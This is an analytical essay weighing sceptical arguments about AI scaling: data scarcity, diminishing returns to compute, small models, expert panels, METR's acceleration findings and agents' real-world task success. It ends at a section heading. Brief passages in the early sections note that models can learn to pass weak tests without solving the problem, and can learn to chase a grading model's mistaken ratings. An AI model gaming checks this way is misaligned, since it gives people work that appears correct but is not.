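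Narayanan and Kapoor described the same kind of loop in AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without any human games. By calculating at length, the program found better moves than its neural network would have chosen immediately. It trained the network on those moves, then used the improved network and more calculation to find even better ones. They wrote that this method might be valuable for writing code but could not bring indefinite improvement in open-ended tasks such as translation.

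The usefulness of synthetic data depends on whether it can be checked reliably. Code and formal proofs can be, but no comparable test can determine whether a translation has captured a writer's irony. Even in programming, a model may learn to pass weak tests without solving the problem. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues likewise found synthetic data promising in mathematics, programming and games, but less certain to help where people cannot easily verify the output.

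### How far the gains have spread

Since the essay appeared, the clearest advances have been consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. Models have proved theorems that a computer can check, found security flaws that an expert can reproduce, and completed longer programming tasks. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of benchmark scores fits this pattern, since the ceiling kept rising only in mathematics.

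There is less evidence that models have improved as much at work that is hard to check. METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, and Altman said in 2026 that language models seem much worse than people at very long tasks that demand good judgment. Higher scores on other kinds of work would not show that gains had spread from code and mathematics, because developers change the pretraining text, the tools and the human feedback at the same time. A better test would be to train a model by reinforcement learning only on code and mathematics, then compare its translations or business plans with those it produced before. The gains would have spread if experts preferred the later ones without knowing which were which.

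Developers can also try to make more work checkable by having one model criticise another's answers or mark them against a list of requirements. This extends the method to essays and advice, but the model being trained then learns to produce whatever the other model rates highly, even when those ratings are mistaken or biased.

Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right that self-play suits only a minority of fields, but the number of fields doesn't show how important they are. Software, which suits self-play unusually well, is a large industry, and much AI research consists of writing and testing code. If METR's tentative explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic is right, progress in this field may help developers improve models in others.

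### Whether a shortage would stop progress

The forecast that human text will become scarce is sound. Web text grows about 3% a year by Kim and colleagues' estimate, while the computation used for pretraining grows about fourfold. Training sets more than double each year, so they must eventually outgrow the supply. The timing is much less certain, and Narayanan and Kapoor sensibly gave no date. They wrote that a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling might remain, or none. Epoch's estimate leaves somewhat more room, because training a model on the full stock of text would take about 1,000 times the computation GPT-4 is thought to have used.

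Progress would not necessarily stop at that point. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which gives a rough idea of how a shortage would affect loss, predicts that the gains from more text shrink gradually rather than end suddenly. In that formula, limited data adds about 0.08 to the loss at 15 trillion tokens and a little under 0.04 at 300 trillion. If the supply stopped growing there, any further text could have lowered the loss by at most that remaining 0.04. However, the formula is unreliable so far beyond the data behind it, and a small difference in loss can matter a good deal to users, as the comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla showed.

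Developers could also keep enlarging models while the amount of text stayed the same. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would bring gains equivalent to about 100 times more computation before pretraining plateaued. Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on the forecast, still called the shortage "a serious bottleneck" in PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data*. But he and his colleagues expected developers to find a way round it, because companies would spend more on looking for one as text became scarcer. In 2022 they polled their own team and put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 at only about 20%.

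Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion was about scaling, not all AI progress, and they expected training computation to keep growing for a while. A shortage of text supports their conclusion if scaling means training ever larger models on ever more human writing. It gives much less reason to expect AI systems to stop improving, because reinforcement learning has already produced large gains without a matching supply of new text. Improvement would stop only if rewritten and repeated text no longer lowered the loss in the largest models, and the gains from reinforcement learning leveled off or remained confined to work that a computer can check.

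## Ord, Hooker and the AI100 panel: each gain costs more

Computation, like text, grows more expensive as developers scale up. Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of AI agents, examines its cost in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He does not expect the scaling laws to fail, but he argues that they describe a very poor rate of return and that people have mistaken a predictable curve for an impressive one.

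### What a lower loss costs

Ord starts from Kaplan and colleagues' formula for computation, in which loss is proportional to C^(−0.05). He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss and turns the formula round to show how much computation a given accuracy requires:

C ∝ (1/L)^20

A tenfold increase in computation therefore lowers the loss by only about 11%. The table applies the same formula to a training run that costs $10 million, assuming the price of computation stays the same.

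| Reduction in loss | Computation needed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8× | $28 million |
| 10% | 8.2× | $82 million |
| 20% | 87× | $870 million |
| 50% | about 1,000,000× | about $10 trillion |

The last row matches a chart in Kaplan and colleagues' paper, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 as computation grows a millionfold. The data needed grows a little more slowly, as roughly the 11th power of accuracy, and the number of parameters grows as the 13th. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but Ord points out that the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3.

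Ord cites estimates from Epoch AI that training computation grows about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together they raise effective compute about twelvefold a year, and algorithms account for some 40% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. But Ord argues that better algorithms change only the constant in the formula. They reduce the computation needed for every step down the curve, but each step still takes the same multiple of the computation needed for the one before.

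### Why people call the same curve a success and a failure

Ord's millionfold figure depends on how he measures improvement. When the loss halves from 6 to 3, perplexity falls from about 400 to 20, and the typical probability that the model gives to the right token rises from 0.25% to 5%. Measured by that probability, a million times the computation makes the model 20 times better rather than twice as good, which is still a small gain for so much computation.

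Ord's figure also cannot apply to current models. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the loss has a floor of 1.69, and Chinchilla was already at about 1.92. No amount of computation could halve that. What a developer can reduce is the part above the floor, and when computation is optimally divided between model size and data, their formula implies

avoidable loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.15)

Halving the avoidable loss then takes about 90 times the computation. Ord says that Hoffmann and colleagues' results make the picture worse, because their curve bends upwards from a straight power law. This is true of total loss, which has to flatten as it approaches the floor, but not of avoidable loss, which falls much faster with computation than Kaplan's exponent suggests.

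Neither calculation measures what the improvement is worth. Ord notes that GPT-3 was noticeably better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, but that each new model used about 70 times as much computation as the one before. In most areas of life, he says, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources, and would take the need for such increases as a sign that the approach was failing. He still thinks AI leaders such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei were right to be impressed in one respect, because the early models were so cheap that a large company could afford to multiply their cost by thousands, and the possible benefits were enormous.

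The commercial value of a model may also rise much faster than its accuracy. Under Kaplan's formula, ten times the computation raises Ord's measure of accuracy by 12%. If revenue rose by only 12%, spending ten times as much would soon become unaffordable. But a system that can process insurance claims without supervision may be worth many times more than a slightly weaker one that needs a person to check every claim. Sinha and colleagues showed how this can happen in their work on long sums. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step can complete tasks ten times as long.

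The evidence on value is mixed. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), finds that AI companies' revenue is growing at historically fast rates while their spending on computation is also reaching record levels. It estimates that generative AI's annual value to American consumers, after subtracting what they paid, rose from $112 billion to $172 billion in the year to early 2026. Most of the tools are free or nearly free, so a developer can create a great deal of value and still struggle to pay for its next training run.

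### The costs of reasoning

Ord's argument extends beyond pretraining. OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. One showed accuracy rising with the computation used in reinforcement learning, and the other with the computation used to answer. Ord finds in both charts the pattern Lovely had noticed, that steady gains in accuracy require exponentially more computation.

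In a later essay on reinforcement learning, Ord compared the slopes of the two charts. Going from about 20% to 80% accuracy took roughly 100 times the inference compute. Accuracy rose only half as steeply with training compute on the charts' logarithmic scale, so the same gain from reinforcement learning would need about 10,000 times the computation. This is a rough reading of one company's charts for one kind of problem, and percentage scores necessarily level off near 100%. Still, the comparison suggests that reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns.

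Developers could ignore this at first because they used so little computation for reinforcement learning. Suppose that pretraining a model takes 100 units of computation and reinforcement learning takes 1. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning barely raises the total, from 101 to 110. Another tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third to 1,100. Progress could be unusually quick during the early increases and then slow down, even if the relation between computation and ability never changed.

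*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forecast from 2026, puts the growth of METR's time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation. This is a good example of a sceptical forecast with a mechanism, because it names the input, explains why growth in that input must slow, and gives a date.

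There is some evidence that the change of method mattered. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared trends on four measures of ability. On three, the trend best fit a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by improvement two to three times as fast as that of other models. The fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI could not separate the effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, because developers increased both over the same few months.

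A company trains a model once and can spread that cost over all its users, but inference adds a cost to every answer. If the model needs ten times as much reasoning to reach an answer, every answer costs ten times as much, and having more users doesn't lower the cost of each one. This could limit which jobs are worth giving to a model, even if it is able to do them.

How long the burden lasts depends on how quickly the same ability becomes cheaper. A model with N parameters uses roughly 2N operations per token when answering, so a model a tenth the size can write ten times as much reasoning with the same computation. If small models keep catching up with older large ones, an answer that is too expensive today may be affordable in a year or two. The newest and hardest tasks at any given time would still be expensive.

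### Smaller models that beat larger ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks that small models have been catching up for years. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she argues that the relationship between training computation and performance is highly uncertain and changing rapidly. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older Falcon 180B. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, though it is only 4.5% of BLOOM's size. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach (2026) reports that Hooker also plotted two years of entries to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and found that these cases were part of a systematic trend.

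The models in these comparisons differ in training data as well as size. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. The table approximates training compute as 6ND operations and applies Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to both models.

| | Llama 3 8B | Falcon 180B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 180 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
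| Tokens per parameter | about 1,900 | about 19 |
| Training operations | 7 × 10^23 | 38 × 10^23 |
| Loss predicted by the formula | 1.95 | 1.88 |
| Operations per token when answering | 1× | 22× |

Llama 3 has fewer parameters than Falcon but was trained on more data. It still took only about a fifth as much computation to train, and the formula wrongly predicts that Falcon is the better model. Something the formula holds constant must differ between the two, such as the quality of the text, the training method or the tuning after pretraining. Hooker is therefore right that ranking these models by size or training computation gives the wrong order.

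Meta also trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on the same text, and it outperforms the 8-billion-parameter version, so scale still mattered. A fair test of size has to compare models that share a recipe. Hooker's examples compare models from different years, so they mostly show that a newer recipe gets better results from the same computation.

The leaderboard trend needs similar care. Training or tuning a small model costs far less than training a large one, so many more teams can try. If a thousand teams enter small models and ten enter large ones, the best small model is chosen from a hundred times as many attempts, some of which may fit the leaderboard's tests unusually well. A better comparison would follow the average model at each size, or compare the best results from equal numbers of attempts.

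Hooker's evidence is a strong argument against measuring scale by parameter count. According to Stanford HAI, reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, while independent estimates of training computation have kept rising. The leading companies, however, have stopped disclosing their parameter counts. Developers seem to be putting the extra computation into more data and further training. A critic who looked only at reported model sizes might conclude that scaling ended in about 2023.

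The distinction also matters for regulation. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker had already questioned rules that treat a model as more dangerous once its training computation passes a fixed amount. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train could be matched two years later with about 10^25, well below a threshold set at the original amount. This serious weakness of fixed thresholds arises because computation has become more productive.

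Falling costs and larger budgets can reinforce each other. A company that learns to train the same model for a third of the price can keep the savings or train a better model for the original price. Cheap small models are bad for a firm whose only advantage was a larger budget, but they are poor evidence that the most capable models will stop improving, since the firms with the largest budgets can use the better training methods too.

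### What the expert panels concluded

People arguing about scaling often cite surveys and expert panels as evidence that the field has turned against it. The most quoted result comes from a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the same association whose survey respondents mostly doubted that neural networks alone could match human intelligence. Of the 475 people who took part in its survey, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

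A clear majority doubted that current methods suffice for general intelligence. A respondent could hold this view and still expect years of rapid progress, or expect AGI soon from a new method. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague, since in early 2025 it could have meant pretraining alone or pretraining combined with the reinforcement learning and long reasoning that companies had just begun to scale up. The result shows what many researchers believed but gives no mechanism, so it should carry less weight than the arguments that led them to that belief.

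Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel to assess the field every five years. Its third report appeared on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel. Hooker was a member, so the report is not wholly independent support for her view. According to Constantin (2026), *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years. But it also finds that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that computation for leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

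The headline above Constantin's article describes scaling as "running out of road", but the panel's own wording is milder. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the panel's list of takeaways. In one, the panel says that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", which is moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute, but doesn't estimate how tight either constraint is or when it would bind. In another, the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and says that, if that pace continues, the next five should surprise people just as much.

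The panel's account of what comes next also contains some tension. Giving a model more time to reason uses more computation, so it is an odd remedy for the high cost of computation. Combining longer reasoning with smaller models resolves part of the problem, because each step then takes less computation. But developers would then be scaling reasoning time instead, and Ord's arithmetic suggests that this brings diminishing returns as well.

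The panel has firmer evidence on money. Constantin reports its findings that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, accounted for more than 15% of American stock-market gains in 2025, and that AI "is not yet paying its way", with no payoff yet visible in national economic statistics or company results. This is a problem for scaling, which needs each generation of models to help pay for the next. Someone has to fund the next generation before the returns arrive, though this doesn't show that that generation will be disappointing.

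Stanford HAI, which also runs AI100, had said earlier in the year in its AI Index that capability "is not plateauing" and is accelerating. The two reports are compatible because the AI Index describes what models can do, while the panel's warning concerns the inputs that developers have used to improve them. A company can face rising costs and still make faster progress if it spends enough or makes better use of what it has.

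### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an unusually direct test of that possibility. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers. Their main measure of ability was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

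METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but computation could still have contributed to progress. If training computation grew fourfold in both years, it could account for much of the progress in each without explaining why the second year was faster.

METR did not expect this result. It reasoned that returns diminish and progress depends on growing computation, so a marked acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary. The size of that increase can be estimated from Epoch AI's growth rates. This estimate assumes that the index rises by the same amount for every tenfold increase in effective compute, and that training computation still grows fourfold a year.

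| Speed compared with the earlier pace | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth needed from everything except training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 12× | 3× |
| 1.3× | 25× | 6× |
| 1.9× | 110× | 28× |
| 3× | 1,700× | 430× |

To improve 1.9 times as fast without faster growth in training computation, Anthropic would have needed a gain of about 28-fold a year from better algorithms, data and other sources, instead of the usual threefold. The calculation is crude, because Epoch's rates describe the whole industry and much of the recent gain came from methods that barely existed when researchers estimated those rates. It still explains why METR's staff were surprised and why a sceptic might suspect that the benchmark index exaggerates the change.

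METR tentatively credits AI-assisted research with most of the acceleration, but adds that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Ord had allowed that AI might speed up its own development. If models became good enough to search for better algorithms, he wrote, expensive scaling could bring developers to a point where further progress came more easily for a while. Returns to computation would still diminish, but human researchers would no longer set the pace of algorithmic progress.

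Anthropic employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls. Users of the company's best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, it would not mean that Anthropic was improving its models 12 times as fast. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments that AI cannot speed up, doing the other half 12 times as fast makes the whole process only about 1.8 times as fast.

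Before METR's report, several observers had suggested that a large one-off increase in computation could explain the gains. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warned that Claude Mythos Preview was a single data point and might reflect a jump in training computation that Anthropic could not sustain. *Over eight months of progress in two* also described more computation as a likely factor, but quoted Anthropic's statement that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. That statement concerned one model, so it doesn't rule out AI becoming more important later in the year. It suggests that part of the acceleration came from a human discovery, which might not recur.

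Besides Mythos, METR's evidence includes scores for models that Anthropic had not released, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also had data on staff numbers, the efficiency of algorithms and the computation available for training. In principle, such data could show how much of the acceleration came from more researchers, experiments and spending. If growth in those inputs explains the acceleration, rather than AI improving itself, the consequences would be different, because a company can't keep doubling its workforce for long.

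Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from settling the matter. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that disclosing the causes would harm the company commercially and show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but the public still can't check the most important part of the explanation.

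METR also warns that the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. The index could also understate progress, as it has sometimes done with growth in real-world effects. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models. For now, the report is good evidence that benchmark progress sped up at one company, but weaker evidence about why.

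### How rising costs affect the pace

How diminishing returns affect the pace of progress depends on how fast resources grow. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the avoidable loss falls by a constant percentage each year, so progress can look steady even though each step takes more effective compute than the last.

The next table uses the exponent of 0.15 from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and assumes that there is always enough good data.

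| Growth in training computation per year | Gain from algorithms per year | Time to halve the avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 1.8 years |
| 2× | 3× | 2.5 years |
| None | 3× | 4.1 years |
| 4× | None | 3.3 years |

If developers stopped increasing their training computation, progress would slow rather than stop. Pretraining would improve at a little under half its former speed, as long as algorithms kept getting better. The slowdown might be larger in practice, because researchers need computation for the experiments that produce better algorithms. They would also have less computation for reinforcement learning.

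It is unclear how long the computation used in training can keep growing fourfold a year. After five years, a training run would need about 1,000 times as much computation. A run that cost $1 billion at the start would cost about $1 trillion if the price of computation did not fall. Cheaper chips would reduce that cost, but probably not to an ordinary level. Ord also lists limits that money cannot quickly remove, including electricity, chip manufacturing and data. Lack of public consent may be another. Constantin notes that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

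This gives critics a sound argument that the growth in computation must slow, perhaps within a few years, and that progress will slow with it unless something else speeds up. METR's findings suggest that something else may already have sped up, at least at Anthropic and on tasks that are easy to check. Ord also mentions that someone might discover a far more efficient method, which neither side can predict from past trends. Such methods can exist, because people learn to reason without reading the whole internet. If someone found one, developers could immediately run it on all the data centres they had built for less efficient methods.

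## Naam, Narayanan and Kapoor: test scores overstate real work

METR measured faster progress at Anthropic mainly on tasks that are easy to check, so a sceptic can accept the measurement and still doubt that AI has improved as much at ordinary work. Ramez Naam argues this by comparing METR's time horizons with success rates on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a reliable new ability takes years to change how companies work.

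### How METR measures a time horizon

The curve that METR fits to find a time horizon is a logistic one, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This S-shaped curve relates the success rate of an AI agent, a model connected to tools that let it act by itself, to the logarithm of the time a task takes a human expert:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 0.25^(1/k). The table uses h = 4 hours and k = 0.6, which is close to the k that METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply.

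| Time the task takes a person | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 30% |

The same agent therefore has a horizon of 4 hours or 24 minutes, depending on the success rate. Neither figure is the time the agent spends on the task.

The human times are the least certain part of the measurement. METR averages the times of successful human attempts at each task and estimates a time where nobody succeeded. Witkin objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own peers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such errors matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time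 changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the slope, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the easier range lies between the horizons of GPT-4 (4 minutes) and OpenAI's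 o1 (40 minutes, according to Lee). METR's trend may exaggerate progress between those two models, but the uneven difficulty does not explain the growth since o1.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

In January 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took people eight hours or more, too few to measure the time horizon of a model that solves most of them. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold every year. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had found a doubling time of about seven months.

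METR added some tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, models did worse where they had to use judgement. One task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Another was to score philosophical arguments, which the models did less well than people. METR (2026) had included a similar test of conceptual reasoning when it examined Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's September release.

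Models are nevertheless improving at designing tests. METR rated the best recent work, by models such as Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Such ratings are hard to convert into a doubling time because they depend on the judges and on where METR sets the bar. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

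METR's update therefore supports a forecast of rapid progress on software tasks with clear answers, but it doesn't show how much of that progress carries over to choosing a research direction.

### Naam's comparison with real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam grants that current AI is impressive and that METR may be measuring its benchmark correctly. He objects to using the results to forecast how soon AI will automate work such as AI research. OpenAI published success rates for its own researchers' tasks in September and November 2026, and Google published a similar chart when it released its Gemini Argon model. From these data, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards because some requests may have been ambiguous or impossible, and faulty tools may have caused some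 failures.

He compares these figures with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, an increase of about five points on the index accompanied a doubling of the 80% horizon. Extending that pattern to newer models gives horizons of about 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real figure, and about 6 hours for Google, 41 times its real figure.

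Those estimates are extrapolations. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times the OpenAI figure, so more than half of the 33-fold gap remains, on a logarithmic scale, when a measured horizon replaces the extrapolated one. Even this comparison is approximate, because the models differ.

A large gap need not matter much if it stays the same size. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a horizon 33 times too long is only about a year and a half ahead of the real one. METR similarly argued in its original paper that even if its measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend still implied that within a decade agents would complete many software tasks that take people days or weeks.

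Naam accepts this reasoning but says the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied. Google's chart covers only one period, so the evidence for a widening gap comes from OpenAI alone.

### What OpenAI counted as success

The tasks in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post, were requests that members of the company's research organisation made to coding agents in their daily work. OpenAI counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. METR's horizons are also expressed in human working time, but METR bases most of its figures on timed human attempts rather than estimates.

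OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could have raised or lowered the success rate. Tasks with clear outcomes are probably easier to check, so the remaining tasks would resemble METR's benchmark and hide some of the difficulty of real work. But a researcher who gets a good answer may close the session, leaving no clear evidence that the agent succeeded.

The September figures also counted tasks as successful when a person had stepped in to help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* emphasises work that agents complete on their own. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

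Success also varied widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with others in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, and the rest are specific tasks.

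| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

An average horizon for "AI research" hides these differences. It also depends on how often staff ask for help with each kind of work.

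### Whether the gap is widening

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of Naam's claim. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two groups on a logarithmic scale, one can draw a curve like METR's through the March results and another through the October results. The curves give the following horizons.

| Success rate | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 hours | 8 hours | 4× |
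| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6× |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

A doubling time of 3.6 months implies 3.8-fold growth over the same seven months. OpenAI's agents fell well short of that at 80% success, as Naam says, but roughly kept up at 30%. The published rates support the 30% result more directly, because agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long.

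The 80% figures are much shakier, since they extend the curves far below two hours. The October value happens to match Naam's, but he corrected for bad requests and faulty tools, and this calculation does not. If one request in ten had been impossible to fulfil, the 80% horizon for the rest would have been about 15 minutes in March and 26 minutes in October, a 1.7-fold increase. This modest assumption changes the result considerably, but growth is still far from METR's trend.

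Agents at OpenAI thus seem to have improved quickly on long tasks that they used to fail almost every time, but slowly at avoiding failures on short ones. A constant failure rate per minute would not produce this pattern, because the horizons at every success rate would grow by the same factor. One possible cause is that agents fail many short requests because they lack specific knowledge about OpenAI's systems, which greater general ability does not provide.

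Naam's choice of 80% is reasonable for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it. But people might not do well by that standard either. On METR's tasks, they succeeded only about half the time when the task took an hour and a half. Nobody has published how often OpenAI's staff would have completed the same requests on the first attempt, so the 16-minute figure can't be compared with a human one.

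### Possible reasons for the gap

Naam's figures could arise even if METR had measured ability accurately. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might finish as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates reflect the speed of its own specialists, 16 minutes of their time could equal 160 minutes by METR's measure. OpenAI's gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold, and Google's from 41-fold to about fourfold. But ten is the upper end of the estimate, and OpenAI says only that it estimated how long "a human" would take. OpenAI could find out how much this matters by timing its researchers on a random sample of the delegated tasks.

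A fixed difference in human speed would make the gap large but not widen it over time, while a change in the tasks that staff delegate could make it large and widen it. Suppose in spring, staff hand over four monitoring jobs for every coding job, and agents complete 70% of the monitoring jobs and 10% of the coding jobs. Overall success is 58%. By autumn, agents complete 79% of the monitoring jobs and 25% of the coding jobs, but staff now hand over three coding jobs for every two monitoring jobs. Overall success falls to 47%, even though the agents have improved at both kinds of job.

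OpenAI says that its researchers have delegated more high-level and longer tasks over time, which makes this explanation plausible. But the mix of tasks could also have shifted towards easier work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), the company warned that changes in what staff delegate may account for part of the rise in success. In its September post, OpenAI also reports notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, where agents do best. We can't tell from the published figures which shift had more effect. OpenAI could measure the change in ability directly by having its October agents redo tasks from March.

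The benchmark itself may also favour AI. METR has acknowledged that its tasks differ from real work in that a program can score all of them, none involves other agents, and few penalise a single mistake heavily or require careful use of scarce resources. Lee adds that workplace goals can change during a project and people may disagree about whether the result is good. If reinforcement learning mainly improves work that a program can check, the gap between AI's performance on the benchmark and in the workplace would grow with every round of training.

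OpenAI's figures don't fit a simple version of that explanation. Agents did well at communication, which is hard to score automatically, and badly at writing code for serving models, which engineers can run and test. But the communication tasks may have been shorter, and the classifier may have graded summaries more leniently than programs. OpenAI would need to compare checkable and uncheckable tasks of the same length to tell these possibilities apart.

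METR has tested one kind of research where the scoring is automatic but the work is open-ended. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, most of it spent on ideas that failed.

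Six models each had up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%, respectively, and the estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Agents were therefore competitive only on small budgets, even though every attempt had a clear score. Such a score is evidently not enough for agents to succeed when the remaining improvements are hard to find, at least for these models, some of which were already old by late 2026.

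Agents can also exceed their measured time horizons. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a member of METR's staff points to agents that have written a web browser and a C compiler, or moved a very large game to a new platform. Each project would take one person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' time horizons suggested. The projects had unusually exact specifications, which agents could always check their work against. A clear goal may therefore matter as much as a task's length. If so, no single time horizon can describe how well agents do on both a compiler and an ordinary request from a colleague.

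Naam's evidence rules out reading METR's chart literally, to mean that an agent with a nine-hour horizon could replace a researcher for a working day. To rule out the forecast that agents will soon do much longer tasks as well, he would need to show that the slow growth at 80% came from ability rather than from the mix of requests, and OpenAI has not published enough to determine this.

### How an unreliable agent can still be useful

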